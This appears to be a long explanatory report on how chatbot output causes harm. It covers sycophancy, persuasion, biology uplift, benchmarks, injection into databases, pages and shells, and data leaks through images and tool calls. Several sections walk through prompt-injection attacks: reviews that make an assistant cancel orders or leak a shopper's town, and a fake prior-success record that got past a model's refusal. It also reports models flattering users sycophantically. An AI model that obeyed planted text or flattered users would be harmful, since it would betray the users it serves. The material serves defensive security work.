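*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people assess medical scenarios with a model's help. The researchers gave 1,298 members of the public ten scenarios and asked them to identify the condition and choose a course of action. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group. According to Nature Asia (2026), the researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that participants often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information, and that the models sometimes gave misleading answers. They concluded that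 current models were not ready for direct patient care, because benchmarks and simulated patients fail to predict what happens with real users.

All three models are old now, but asking chatbots about health is common. More than 5% of ChatGPT messages worldwide are about health, and 40 million Americans ask it medical questions every day, according to OpenAI figures in The Decoder's *More than five percent of ChatGPT messages worldwide are about health*.

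A model can also mislead users by flattering them or agreeing with them excessively, which researchers call sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025) measured how common this is in 11 models, using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. In all the chosen posts, other users had voted that the poster was in the wrong. On average, the models said the poster was not at fault in 51% of these cases.

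They then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a model for eight rounds. The researchers had modified the model to be either sycophantic or not, and checked that the sycophantic version endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models did. Afterwards, participants answered questions on scales from 1 to 7. Those who had talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right than the other group did, a 25% increase. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, a 10% decrease.

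The participants rated the sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. This makes the problem harder to correct, because a developer who trains a model on users' ratings may reward it for flattery.

Cheng and colleagues also found that the sycophantic model mentioned the other person in the conflict less often, which may explain part of the effect. If so, the model's output could mislead a user even if every statement in it were true, for example by leaving out his sister's side of an argument. The sister would then bear some of the harm, although she took no part in the conversation.

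The experiment measured intentions immediately after a chat, so it doesn't show how many people failed to apologise. The researchers also chose fairly low-stakes conflicts to avoid distressing anyone. The effects were larger in a separate experiment with 804 people who read about made-up disputes, at about two points on the first scale and one and a half on the second. The smaller figures from the live chat are probably a better guide to ordinary use. In the version published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report three experiments with 2,405 participants in total and reach the same main conclusion.

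### Misuse

In the third route, the user means to do harm. He asks for something he lacks, such as technical knowledge, a plan or a convincing letter. The model supplies it, he understands it, and he uses it against someone who may never know a model was involved.

If a reader uses instructions in the output to harm others, the harm is still content-level, because the instructions would be just as useful to him on paper and would cause no harm if nobody read them. Output encoding would leave them readable. In C(output, reader), the reader is the wrongdoer, and the harm includes what he does to others.

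A fraudulent letter written by a language model often has two readers, the fraudster who decides to send it and the victim who decides to pay. If the fraudster connects the model to a mail program and stops checking the letters, the harm is still content-level because the victim has to read a letter and believe it.

Someone who uses a model's output to do harm deserves most of the blame. Whether the model adds to the danger depends on what that person could have done without it, since the same knowledge may be in a library or on YouTube. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much more harm a person could do with the model than without it.

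Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, measured uplift in a randomised trial. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks modelled on the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The participants worked alone, with safety training but no scientific protocols. Of these, 76 could use the internet but not language models, and the other 77 could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial tested what the models could contribute rather than how well the classifiers blocked requests.

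Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, which was the main outcome, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). That difference is far too small to show that models made people less successful. With only nine successes overall, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which is compatible with anything from a large reduction in success to more than a doubling.

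Other results point to a modest benefit. The model group succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8%, against 55.3% of the internet group), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. After the planned analyses, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to language models multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of these, a larger share of the model group than of the internet group completed the step. This suggests that models helped people get started and progress further, even though few in either group finished.

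In a trial of mid-2025 models, the models often recommended the wrong genetic sequences and materials, and people in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Unreliable answers that endanger patients may also hinder people trying to cause harm. That protection would weaken as models became more accurate, so the trial can't establish how much newer models help.

### Persuasion

Models are already more persuasive than trained people, at least in text chats. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or a model that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic.

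| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved, compared with the control group | Further shift that AI achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and stood to win up to £1,000. Some later returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Their average result rose to 9.7 points, but the improvement was not statistically significant, and the AI stayed 4.1 points ahead.

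The amount of text the AI wrote seems to explain most of its lead. The AI wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and participants' suspicion that their partner had lied or made things up was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the share of false claims. People who can't tell which claims are false risk relying on false ones, even when the person who deployed the model meant well.

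In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, professional canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and Claude Opus 4.6 raised them by 21.3 pence. The charity was genuine, but the same ability would be useful to a fraudster collecting for a fake one. Hackenburg and colleagues list scams among the possible uses.

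The effects fade a great deal. Five to ten months after the first three experiments, the AI's influence on attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' influence was no longer detectable. The donation experiment had no detectable effect on a new decision about four and a half months later. This decay would not hinder a fraudster who needs a payment the same day. Political campaigns would be more limited by it, and by the difficulty of getting unpaid strangers to chat for 14 minutes, the typical length in the attitude experiments.

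### Why this harm is hard to measure

Content-level harm is less repeatable than an application-level failure, such as an apostrophe breaking a database query, because it depends on the reader. Advice to eat less may suit one person and encourage an eating disorder in another. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people who began fairly opposed to a proposal and 3.7 among those who began fairly favourable, though the second group also had less room to become more favourable.

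Evaluators often don't know who the reader is. The company Mpathic tested six major models on conversations about suicide and eating disorders, including 300 suicide role plays designed by 50 licensed clinicians. The models generally handled explicit suicide risk better than ambiguous cases, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). Some of the eating-disorder signals looked like ordinary talk of fitness or discipline. Experts can also disagree about what a good reply is. Clinicians who judged ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

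Harm can also build up over a conversation in which no single reply looks alarming. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, quotes the psychiatrist Marlynn Wei, who describes a "relational drift" from everyday uses towards personal advice. A test with one question and one answer can't detect this drift.

Long conversations also give a model more chances to fail. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports OpenAI's claim that its newer models followed safety policies in roughly 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. If failures were independent, a 20-response conversation would have an 18% chance of containing at least one failure at the newer rate and a 95% chance at the older one. These figures are rough because real failures probably cluster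 in certain conversations, but they show why a score per response can sound more reassuring than a score per person.

The most difficult part is the comparison with what would have happened otherwise:

harm caused = C(output, reader) − C(alternative, reader)

The alternative is whatever the person would have read or heard if the model had not replied, which might be a search result, a friend's opinion or nothing at all. Harm measured against this alternative can be negative, which means that the model helped. Mills Rodrigo cites a government study in which 18.1% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had a major depressive episode in 2023, and 40% of those received no mental health treatment. The alternative to a mediocre chatbot may have been no conversation at all for some of these teenagers and a conversation with a parent for others.

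Experiments differ in what they compare the model with. Hong and colleagues compared models with the ordinary internet, which is close to what a novice would otherwise have. Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic model with a less sycophantic one, so their result measures the effect of sycophancy, not of using a chatbot at all. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that much political advocacy is already selective or misleading, so whether AI persuasion leaves people worse informed depends on whether it is less accurate than what it replaces.

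Researchers can't ethically assign suicidal people at random to a chatbot that encourages suicide, so they have to rely on reported cases, some of which are now the subject of lawsuits. Digital Trends, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, mentions at least seven suicides that followed long ChatGPT conversations, but cautions that the association doesn't prove the chatbot caused them. People in distress may seek out chatbots, which would produce an association even if the replies had no effect. The conversation logs in a particular case can still be strong evidence of what the model encouraged, even if the total harm is uncertain.

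### The AILuminate categories

Because actual harm is so difficult to observe, developers usually test for hazardous text instead. MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks, publishes one widely applicable test for general-purpose chatbots. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, describe its 12 hazard categories, which fall into three groups:

| Group | Categories |
|---|---|
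| Physical hazards, which could lead to bodily harm | Violent crimes; sex-related crimes; child sexual exploitation; suicide and self-harm; indiscriminate weapons |
| Nonphysical hazards, which could lead to crime or to other individual or social harm | Nonviolent crimes; intellectual property; defamation; hate; privacy |
| Contextual hazards, which matter in some applications and not in others | Specialised advice on elections, finance, health or law; sexual content |

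The official test sends a chatbot 12,000 secret prompts, 1,000 for each category. A group of language models then judges whether each response violates the rules, and people check a small sample of the judgements. The chatbot receives a grade from Poor to Excellent.

All 12 categories depend on what a response means. For violent crimes, weapons and self-harm, a response may describe the subject but may not "enable, encourage, or endorse" the act. A character in a story may urge an accomplice to rob a bank, but a chatbot may not use the same words to urge its user to do so, so the evaluator has to work out who is addressing whom. For defamation, the evaluator has to judge whether a damaging statement about a living person is false. Even the privacy category, which forbids passwords and bank details, depends on recognising that a string of characters is somebody's password.

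The categories don't match the three routes exactly. Suicide and self-harm belongs mainly to direct harm, and weapons to misuse. Specialised advice is closest to mistaken reliance, but the evaluators check for a disclaimer, such as a suggestion to consult a professional, and ignore whether the advice is correct. A response with a dangerously wrong dose would therefore pass if it included a disclaimer, while one with the correct dose would fail without it. This rule is easier to apply consistently than a medical fact-check, but a good grade in this category is a poor measure of how often a chatbot misinforms people.

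AILuminate also tests only one prompt and response at a time, so it leaves out the gradual effects of a long conversation. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues acknowledge this and state they did not develop the taxonomy to assess the risk of actual harm. A high grade means a chatbot rarely produced forbidden content in response to these prompts.

The grade also doesn't cover what software does with a response. An apostrophe in a response can break a database query without violating any of the 12 rules, whereas instructions for breaking into a database violate the rule on nonviolent crimes because of what a reader could do with them.

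## Output that a browser, database or shell runs as code

The kettle's apostrophe and a deliberate SQL injection disrupt the shop's stock query in the same way. In both cases, the programmer wrote a command with a slot for data, and the text in the slot changed how the database parsed the command. *The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications* (Su and Wassermann, 2006) gave the first formal definition of this kind of attack, before anyone connected a language model to a database.

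### A slot and the text that fills it

The shop might save a note with this template:

```
INSERT INTO notes (product, note) VALUES (17, 'SUMMARY')
```

The shop's software replaces the word SUMMARY with the model's output and sends the result to the database. The database parses it, which means it arranges the characters into a tree according to SQL's grammar. The top node is the whole command, and the nodes below it are smaller units such as the table's name, the number 17 and the quoted text. If the summary is "Boils fast", one node covers exactly those two words.

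Su and Wassermann treat an application as a function P, which joins the programmer's fixed strings to one or more inputs after applying whatever filters the programmer chose:

q = P(i₁, …, iₙ)

The programmer also chooses a set U of grammatical units that an input may form, such as a piece of text or a number. The query q is a command injection attack if two conditions hold:

- The database can parse q as a valid query.
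- At least one filtered input fails to form a single unit of a kind in U. In other words, no permitted node in the tree covers exactly that input.

"The kettle's lid comes loose" doesn't meet the first condition because the words after the apostrophe aren't valid SQL. This input causes a malfunction but isn't an attack. A successful SQL injection meets both conditions because the whole string still parses, but the attacker's input starts in the middle of one unit and runs into another, so no single node in the parse tree covers it.

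The definition leaves out intent, so a model can meet both conditions by accident. Suppose the shop also asks the model for a star rating and pastes the reply into an unquoted slot for a number. The model replies "4-5", meaning between four and five stars. SQL treats this as a subtraction, and the kettle gets a rating of minus one. The definition counts this as an attack if U contains only plain numbers, but not if U also allows arithmetic.

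Escaping apostrophes would not prevent the negative rating. Su and Wassermann describe an online shop with the same weakness. Its code escaped every quotation mark in a customer's input, but one field held a number, so an attacker could add an always-true condition without using quotation marks. The page then displayed every stored credit card number.

The tool SQLCHECK puts markers around each input, parses the query with a grammar that allows markers only around permitted units, and removes the markers before the query runs. It was tested on five web applications, each written in two programming languages. For each language, it blocked all 18,424 attack requests and allowed all 3,824 ordinary ones, adding about three milliseconds per query. The attacks came from published lists and were not designed to defeat SQLCHECK. Markers are much more reliable here than in a model's prompt because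 a parser applies fixed rules to them.

### From a stranger's review to the shop's page

The same definition applies to web pages and shell commands, as Su and Wassermann point out. On the shop's page, the template is a paragraph with a slot for the summary. If the model copies a reviewer's bold tags into the summary, the shop's software produces this:

```
<p>Boils fast. The lid comes <b>loose</b>.</p>
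```

The shop meant the paragraph to contain only text. The browser parses it as some text, a bold element and a full stop, so a stranger's words have changed the structure of the page. A script element would get into the page the same way.

With output encoding, the same paragraph becomes:

```
<p>Boils fast. The lid comes &lt;b&gt;loose&lt;/b&gt;.</p>
```

The browser now treats the whole summary as text and displays the tags as the reviewer typed them. The shopper sees some odd punctuation, but the summary can add only text to the page.

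The right encoding depends on where the output will be used. For example, OWASP recommends HTML encoding for web pages and SQL escaping for database queries. If the shop encoded every summary for HTML as soon as it left the model, the stock database could end up containing a note about the "kettle&amp;#39;s lid", which the purchasing team would have to decipher. It is better to keep the original text and encode it separately for each use.

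### How a model hides the attacker

The shop can't reliably stop the bold tags by rejecting reviews that contain angle brackets, because the reviewer can ask in plain English for summaries to put "loose" in HTML bold. If the model complies, the angle brackets first appear in its output, after the review has passed the check.

*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) describes a demonstration on DeepSeek's chat page. The prompt asked the model to decode a string in Base64, which represents data as ordinary letters, digits and a few symbols. The decoded reply was HTML containing a script. The chat page ran the script, which could read the user's login token. The script ran in the chat where someone had typed the prompt. To affect other people, an attacker would need an application to save such a reply, perhaps as a support ticket, and later display it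 to them without encoding the HTML.

Developers may also be less suspicious of a model's output than of a stranger's review. In the shop's code, the summary comes from a function the programmer called, much like a price from the shop's database, and nothing about the variable shows that a reviewer influenced its contents. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian conclude that the model usually gives an attacker a way to reach an existing weakness rather than creating the weakness.

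MITRE compares many of these cases to second-order SQL injection, which hides the source of the text in a similar way. Suppose a customer registers under the name O'Brian. The registration code escapes the apostrophe, and the database stores the name with an ordinary apostrophe. A month later, another part of the program loads the name and pastes it into a query for his orders. The programmer who wrote that part assumed that a value from the company's own database was safe and didn't escape the apostrophe, so the query fails. An attacker could register a name containing SQL code that the database would run as part of the query.

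Models are harder to handle than the comparison suggests in one respect. A database returns the name exactly as it stored it, so someone could at least check it for dangerous characters at registration. But a model can translate, decode or paraphrase a review, so no one can reliably predict the characters in the summary by inspecting the review. The shop has to protect the sink, where the final text is available.

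### When the model writes the whole command

Output encoding and parameterised queries confine text to a fixed part of a page or query, so they don't help when an application asks the model to write the entire command. *Generative AI Models* (2024) gives the example of a website where the user describes a maths problem in ordinary language, the model writes a program to solve it, and the website runs the program. An attacker could word the problem so that the program encrypts a connected database or returns its contents.

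Su and Wassermann's definition can't separate useful queries from harmful ones when the model writes the whole query. The definition relies on the fixed parts of a query to show what the programmer intended, but here the whole query is a single input with no fixed parts. If U excludes complete commands, every query the model writes counts as an attack, including the useful ones. If U includes them, no query counts as an attack, even one that deletes every table.

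Su and Wassermann described a version of this problem in 2006. Bugzilla, a bug tracker, lets users save search conditions and reuse them. They note that parameters don't work for applications like this, because a parameter can hold only a value and the user has saved part of the query itself. A malicious user of such an application could save a harmful fragment under a harmless label and wait for a colleague to run it.

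OWASP advises using parameterised queries for all database operations involving model output, but this advice overlooks the difference. One of its examples of improper output handling is an application that runs queries written by a model "without proper parameterization". If a model writes a command to delete a table, there is no value to separate from the command. Parameters can still help a little. When a user asks about orders from O'Brian, the model could write a query with a blank for the name, and the application could supply the name separately. The apostrophe would then cause no trouble, but the model could still write a command that deletes the orders instead of reading them.

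| What the model supplies | Example | What limits the harm |
|---|---|---|
| A value in a query | A note about the kettle | A parameterised query |
| Text in a web page | The kettle summary | HTML encoding |
| Text for another program | The words on a shelf label | Starting the label program directly, without a shell, and passing the words as one argument |
| Formatted text | An answer with headings and bold type | A sanitiser that keeps an allowlist of harmless tags and removes the rest |
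| A whole query | "Which kettle sold best in May?" | A read-only account that can open only the sales table |
| A whole program | A solution to a maths problem | An isolated machine with no network connection or customer data, and a time limit |

An allowlist specifies what a program will accept, and the program refuses everything else. For a whole query, the allowlist might cover certain tables and operations. The measures in the last two rows limit what a bad command can reach, but they don't guarantee that the query or program is correct. A sales query could stay within its permissions and still mislead the purchasing team by counting cancelled orders.

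A developer can often avoid the problem by going back to fixed queries with slots for the model to fill. The shop could write twenty such queries about sales and stock, and let the model choose one and fill in the product and the month. The purchasing team could no longer ask questions those queries don't cover, but nobody could use a question about kettles to delete the kettle records.

The shop would still have to check the values. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a customer-service chatbot that took an order number from the user's message and passed it to a lookup function. The function didn't check who owned the order, so the chatbot gave out other customers' e-mail and delivery addresses. Neither encoding nor parameters would have helped, because another customer's order number is in the same valid format as the user's own.

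### Confusing a slot with a program

Developers sometimes let a model's output run as code by mistake. Jinja2 is a program that fills in templates, such as "Dear NAME", and can also evaluate expressions in them. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe an application that passed a model's reply to Jinja2 as the template itself. An attacker could get the model to include an expression in its reply that would run a command on the server when Jinja2 evaluated it. The developer could have prevented this by writing a fixed template and supplying the reply as a value, because Jinja2 would then have inserted the expression as ordinary text.

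Other cases involve both kinds of fault. The security company Snyk examined a server that lets models run commands for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools. The server passed each command to a shell, so a second command could be added after a semicolon. Because such servers often run on a developer's own computer, an attacker may be unable to contact them directly. In the attack that Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe, the attacker plants an instruction in a file instead. A developer opens the file in a coding assistant and asks for a list of stored data, and the model adds the attacker's command to its tool call.

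Starting the AWS program directly would keep a shell from interpreting the semicolon, but the model would still write the AWS command. A single, correctly formed command can delete stored data, and only the permissions on the developer's AWS account would prevent that.

### Asking a chatbot to attack its own database

In *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023) tested applications in which a model writes whole queries. They built a small job-listings site with a chatbot, using LangChain, a popular library for connecting models to databases and other tools. When a user asked the chatbot a question, the model wrote an SQL query, LangChain ran it, and the model turned the results into an answer. The chatbot's database account could read and change everything in the database.

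The researchers chose seven attacks and ran each one 30 times with GPT-3.5. Where they could, they tested both LangChain's "chain", which runs one query per question, and its "agent", which can run several. Later they repeated the attacks on a bookshop with a chatbot and tried four defences. The table combines the success rates from the job site with the defences that worked in the bookshop.

| Attack | Chain | Agent | Defence that stopped it |
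|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a table | 100% | 100% | Database permissions |
| Change someone's record | 100% | 100% | Database permissions |
| Copy out a whole table | 100% | 100% | Query rewriting, or loading the user's data in advance |
| Change data although the prompt forbids it | 100% | 100% | Database permissions |
| Read another user's data although the prompt forbids it | 100% | 100% | Query rewriting, or loading the user's data in advance |
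| Plant text that makes the chatbot give others a false answer | 100% | 60% | A second model that checks query results |
| Plant text that makes the chatbot change a user's e-mail address | Not possible | 100% | Database permissions, or the second model |

The first three attacks needed no trickery, because LangChain's default prompt placed no limits on what a user could request. Pedro and colleagues then told the model to refuse any request that would change the database. The model refused a crude request to ignore this rule, but complied when they pasted in an invented record of the same command succeeding earlier and then repeated the command.

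A privacy rule also failed. The researchers told the model which user was asking and forbade it to return anyone else's data. When user 1 asked for user 2's e-mail address, the model wrote a query for a record belonging to both users at once, which returned nothing. When user 1 claimed to be user 2, the model wrote a query for user 2's address, and the database returned it.

In the last two attacks, the attacker never used the chatbot. He put his text in a job description on the site, and in the bookshop test he put it in a product review. The text took effect when someone else asked about the jobs or the reviews. One version made the chatbot say there were no job postings. This is a content-level harm, even though the attack passed through a database. The query was legitimate and the harm came from the user believing the answer, so no database setting could have stopped it.

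None of the four defences is a parameterised query. Database permissions gave the chatbot an account that could only read. Query rewriting replaced each sensitive table with a smaller one that contained only the current user's rows. For user 5, a request for every e-mail address became:

```
SELECT email FROM
  (SELECT * FROM users WHERE user_id = 5) AS users_alias
```

The model can still write a query for all the addresses, but the database returns only one. Rewriting a query took 1.87 milliseconds on average. The second model took about 0.4 seconds to check a result. Pedro and colleagues regard this check as a partial defence because an attacker can try to manipulate the second model too.

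The researchers also tried the attacks on six other models, though two of these were too unreliable to run the agent. GPT-4 resisted best and required more complicated prompts, and they couldn't reproduce the e-mail attack on it. All of these models are now several generations old, so the success rates are out of date, but the paper's argument for limiting what the database account can do doesn't depend on the model. The paper appeared under a new title at a software engineering conference in 2025.

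More recent work also finds that how often an attack succeeds depends on the model. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built a concert-ticket site whose assistant could request any web address, including internal ones, and found large differences in attack success rates among seven models. Changing the model does not remove the site's ability to request any address.

### How common these flaws are

In a project called LLMSmith, Tong Liu and colleagues looked for applications and libraries that run code from a model. They first analysed each program's source code to find a path from a user's input, through the model, to a function that runs code, then tried to exploit that path with a prompt. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian report that the project found 20 vulnerabilities in 11 frameworks (libraries on which developers build applications), and that 11 of the vulnerabilities received CVE numbers.

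*A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (2023) gives an earlier count that includes finished applications. Researchers tested 51 of these and found 17 vulnerable, 16 to remote code execution and one to SQL injection. A third is a high proportion, but the sample is small and dates from the first year of ChatGPT's popularity, so it can't serve as an estimate for today.

Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, searched three public vulnerability databases for 230 open-source components taken from a site that pays people for finding faults in AI software, and found 2,888 vulnerabilities. Five security researchers then determined whether each attack needed a model to do something, such as write a query or choose a tool. Only 41 of them did, or about 1.4%.

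| What the software did with the model's output | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Ran it as code or evaluated it as an expression | 20 |
| Ran it as a database query | 7 |
| Used it to choose or carry out an action with a tool | 7 |
| Displayed it as part of a page or interface | 4 |
| Parsed it and passed it to another function | 3 |

Most of the other vulnerabilities were ordinary faults in software that happens to involve AI. One, for example, let an attacker run code by supplying a harmful model file. The code ran when someone loaded the file, before the model produced any output. Larger totals may include such faults too. *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (2025) analyses 529 vulnerabilities in 77 projects, but Ma and colleagues point out that such collections usually select vulnerabilities by project, without checking whether a model takes part in the attack.

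The figure of 41 is probably too low for the components studied, because the researchers excluded unclear cases and could count only published faults. It is also a poor guide to private applications, where a company may fix a careless query without telling anyone. About half of the 41 faults (51.2%) were rated "critical", the highest severity. Four familiar types of injection accounted for 65.9% of the 41, which may help explain why so few people have filed anything under CWE-1426.

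### Three flaws and where to fix them

One of the earliest published flaws of this kind was CVE-2023-29374, in LangChain's component for solving maths problems. Ma and colleagues list it as a case where a prompt could make the model generate harmful code that reached a downstream sink. The root cause was that the model could write whole programs without enough restriction on what they could do. A maths component needs only arithmetic, so a calculator that accepts numbers and a short allowlist of operations can replace a general-purpose interpreter. The website in *Generative AI Models* could use the same remedy if its users need only calculations.

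LlamaIndex, another library for connecting models to data, had a call that ran whatever SQL a model wrote, using SQLite, a small database program. SQLite has a command for attaching a second database, which creates a file if none exists. Because LlamaIndex didn't restrict the queries, an attacker could get the model to write one that created files wherever the attacker chose (CVE-2024-12911). The developers fixed this with SQLite's authoriser, which checks each action as the database prepares to carry it out. They denied the attach action and continued to allow ordinary reads.

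ChuanhuChatGPT, a web interface for chatbots, had a flaw that could let a script in a model's reply run in the browser (CVE-2024-3402). Its chat window was built with Gradio, a library for making such interfaces. Gradio can remove dangerous HTML, but the developers had turned this feature off. They fixed the flaw by turning it back on for the chat window.

Ma and colleagues also asked AI coding agents to repair these faults, and the failed attempts show why the location of a fix matters. One agent's fix for LlamaIndex searched the model's SQL for dangerous words, but it rejected harmless queries that used "attach" as a name. For ChuanhuChatGPT, an agent escaped HTML in the code that normally prepares messages. This stopped three versions of the attack, but messages that already had formatting bypassed that code and reached the browser unescaped.

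Both agents tried to recognise bad text before it reached the sink. The developers put their fixes at the sink, where SQLite can determine which action a query will perform and every message passes through the same display code. The researchers tested each repair with fixed examples of malicious output, without running a live model. The same test would be sensible for the shop, whose programmer can put an apostrophe, a bold tag and a semicolon in a made-up kettle summary and see what each downstream system does with it.

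## Output that leaks data or acts with the user's permissions

A kettle summary can pass the shop's tests with apostrophes, tags and semicolons and still do application-level harm. The browser might load a picture from an address in the summary, or the shop's software might carry out a request to cancel an order that came with it. This kind of harm doesn't need injected code, because the shop may well want its assistant to show pictures and cancel orders.

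### How a picture can carry data away

Many chat windows render Markdown, a notation that uses ordinary punctuation to mark headings, links and images. When a model's answer includes a Markdown image, the chat window turns it into an HTML image element, and the browser requests the picture from whatever address the model wrote.

A web address can contain data as well as the name of a page. For example, an address on a weather site might end in "town=Leeds" so that the server sends the map for Leeds. Whoever runs a server can record every address that browsers request from it, including the data in each one.

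Suppose the shop lets its assistant see the shopper's account so that it can answer questions about delivery. A reviewer could then learn which town she lives in without ever using the assistant himself:

1. The reviewer writes that any summary should end with a picture from his website, and that the picture's address should include the reader's town.
2. A shopper asks whether the kettle is any good. The shop's software puts her question, her account details and the reviews into the prompt.
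3. The model writes a summary, followed by the picture in Markdown, with "Leeds" in its address.
4. The chat window converts the answer to HTML, and the browser requests the picture.
5. The reviewer's server records the address and returns a photograph of a kettle.
6. The shopper reads the summary and sees the photograph.

At step 6, the answer looks harmless. What it says about the kettle may all be true, and the browser shows the photograph instead of the address. Someone who inspected the raw output at step 3 could notice the town's name, but the chat window doesn't show it, and the browser sends the request before the shopper has read anything.

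The leak is application-level by both tests. Nothing would leak if the shop printed the answer on paper, and the shopper's town would still reach the reviewer if the browser loaded the page while she was away. The sink is the browser's image loading. A sanitiser that keeps harmless tags may well keep this one, since an image runs no code. The leak would also not count as injection under Su and Wassermann's definition if the programmer meant to allow images in answers.

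### Tool calls and the confused deputy

A tool call is output that software obeys. If the shopper asks the assistant to cancel her order for a toaster, the model might write:

```
{"tool": "cancel_order", "order": 5012}
```

The shop's software parses this, checks that order 5012 belongs to the shopper, and cancels it. Suppose she has also ordered the kettle and asks how to descale it. A reviewer has claimed that the maker recalled the kettle and that the assistant should cancel any open order for it. If the model follows the review, it writes the same kind of tool call with her kettle's order number. That order is hers too, so the check succeeds and the software cancels it.

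The reviewer lacked the authority to cancel the order himself, but he got the assistant to use its authority to cancel it. This makes the assistant a confused deputy, a program misled into using its authority for someone who lacks it.

The term comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, and could name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features customers used. To let it save them, Tymshare had given it permission to write to files in the compiler's directory, which also contained the billing file. Customers did not have this permission, but a customer who gave the billing file's name for the debugging output could make the compiler overwrite the bills.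 The operating system did check permissions, but it checked the compiler's, and the compiler was allowed to write to the billing file (*The Confused Deputy*, lecture slides, University of Texas).

Hardy subtitled the paper "or why capabilities might have been invented". A capability is a reference to something that also carries the permission to use it. If customers had needed to give the compiler an open file instead of a file name, none could have given it the billing file, because no customer could open it.

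This remedy works for some confused assistants. The customer-service chatbot that looked up any order number would have been safe if the lookup had used the customer's own permissions. But the software that cancels the kettle already uses only the shopper's permissions. The attacker is the reviewer, and no check on the shopper's account can reveal that he prompted the cancellation, because the tool call contains only a function name and an order number. OWASP's advice not to give a model more privileges than the end user is good, but an attacker can still misuse those privileges through a model that has exactly the ones the user has.

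The shop could instead ask the shopper to confirm the cancellation, in a message that its own software writes. It could also withhold the cancellation tool whenever the prompt contains reviews. Some designs go further and restrict where data from untrusted text can flow.

### Willison's three conditions

A stranger can steal data through an assistant when three conditions hold together, according to Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. The assistant has access to private data, it takes in untrusted content, and it has some way to communicate with the outside. Removing any of these would have kept the shopper's town from the reviewer:

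| Condition | In the kettle example | If the shop removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | The prompt contains the shopper's account details | The picture's address has nothing from her account in it |
| Untrusted content | The prompt contains strangers' reviews | The reviewer has no way to ask for the picture |
| A way out | The browser loads pictures from any server | The model may still write the address, but nobody receives it |

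A browser that requests an outside picture reveals its internet address and the time of the request, even if the prompt contained no private data. Blocking the route by which data leaves doesn't stop the reviewer from influencing the summary, so he could still mislead the shopper about the kettle.

The conditions also cover only data theft. Cancelling the order doesn't require sending data out, because the damage happens inside the shop's own systems. A developer who considers the assistant safe after blocking external images would have overlooked every tool that can make changes.

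The ways data can leave a system are also easy to overlook. Willison counts any tool that can make a web request, even if it only loads an image or offers a link for the user to click. His *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* recounts a demonstration against Antigravity, a programming tool from Google. A web page posing as an integration guide got the model to collect passwords and code from the user's workspace, then visit an attacker's site with a browser tool. In Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, a conference talk on Microsoft's Copilot assistants, data could leave through an HTML preview. A single tool can meet all three conditions. GitHub's connector for models could read public bug reports, which anyone can write. It could also open private code and publish changes where outsiders could see them.

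By June 2025, Willison had listed 17 products and tools in which researchers had found such leaks, beginning with ChatGPT in April 2023. Vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route the data took out. Of the three conditions, a route out is probably the easiest to give up, because people want an assistant that can read their mail and the web, but few will miss images from unknown servers. However, a vendor can block only the routes in its own product, so someone who connects a mail reader from one company to a web tool from another may still combine all three conditions.

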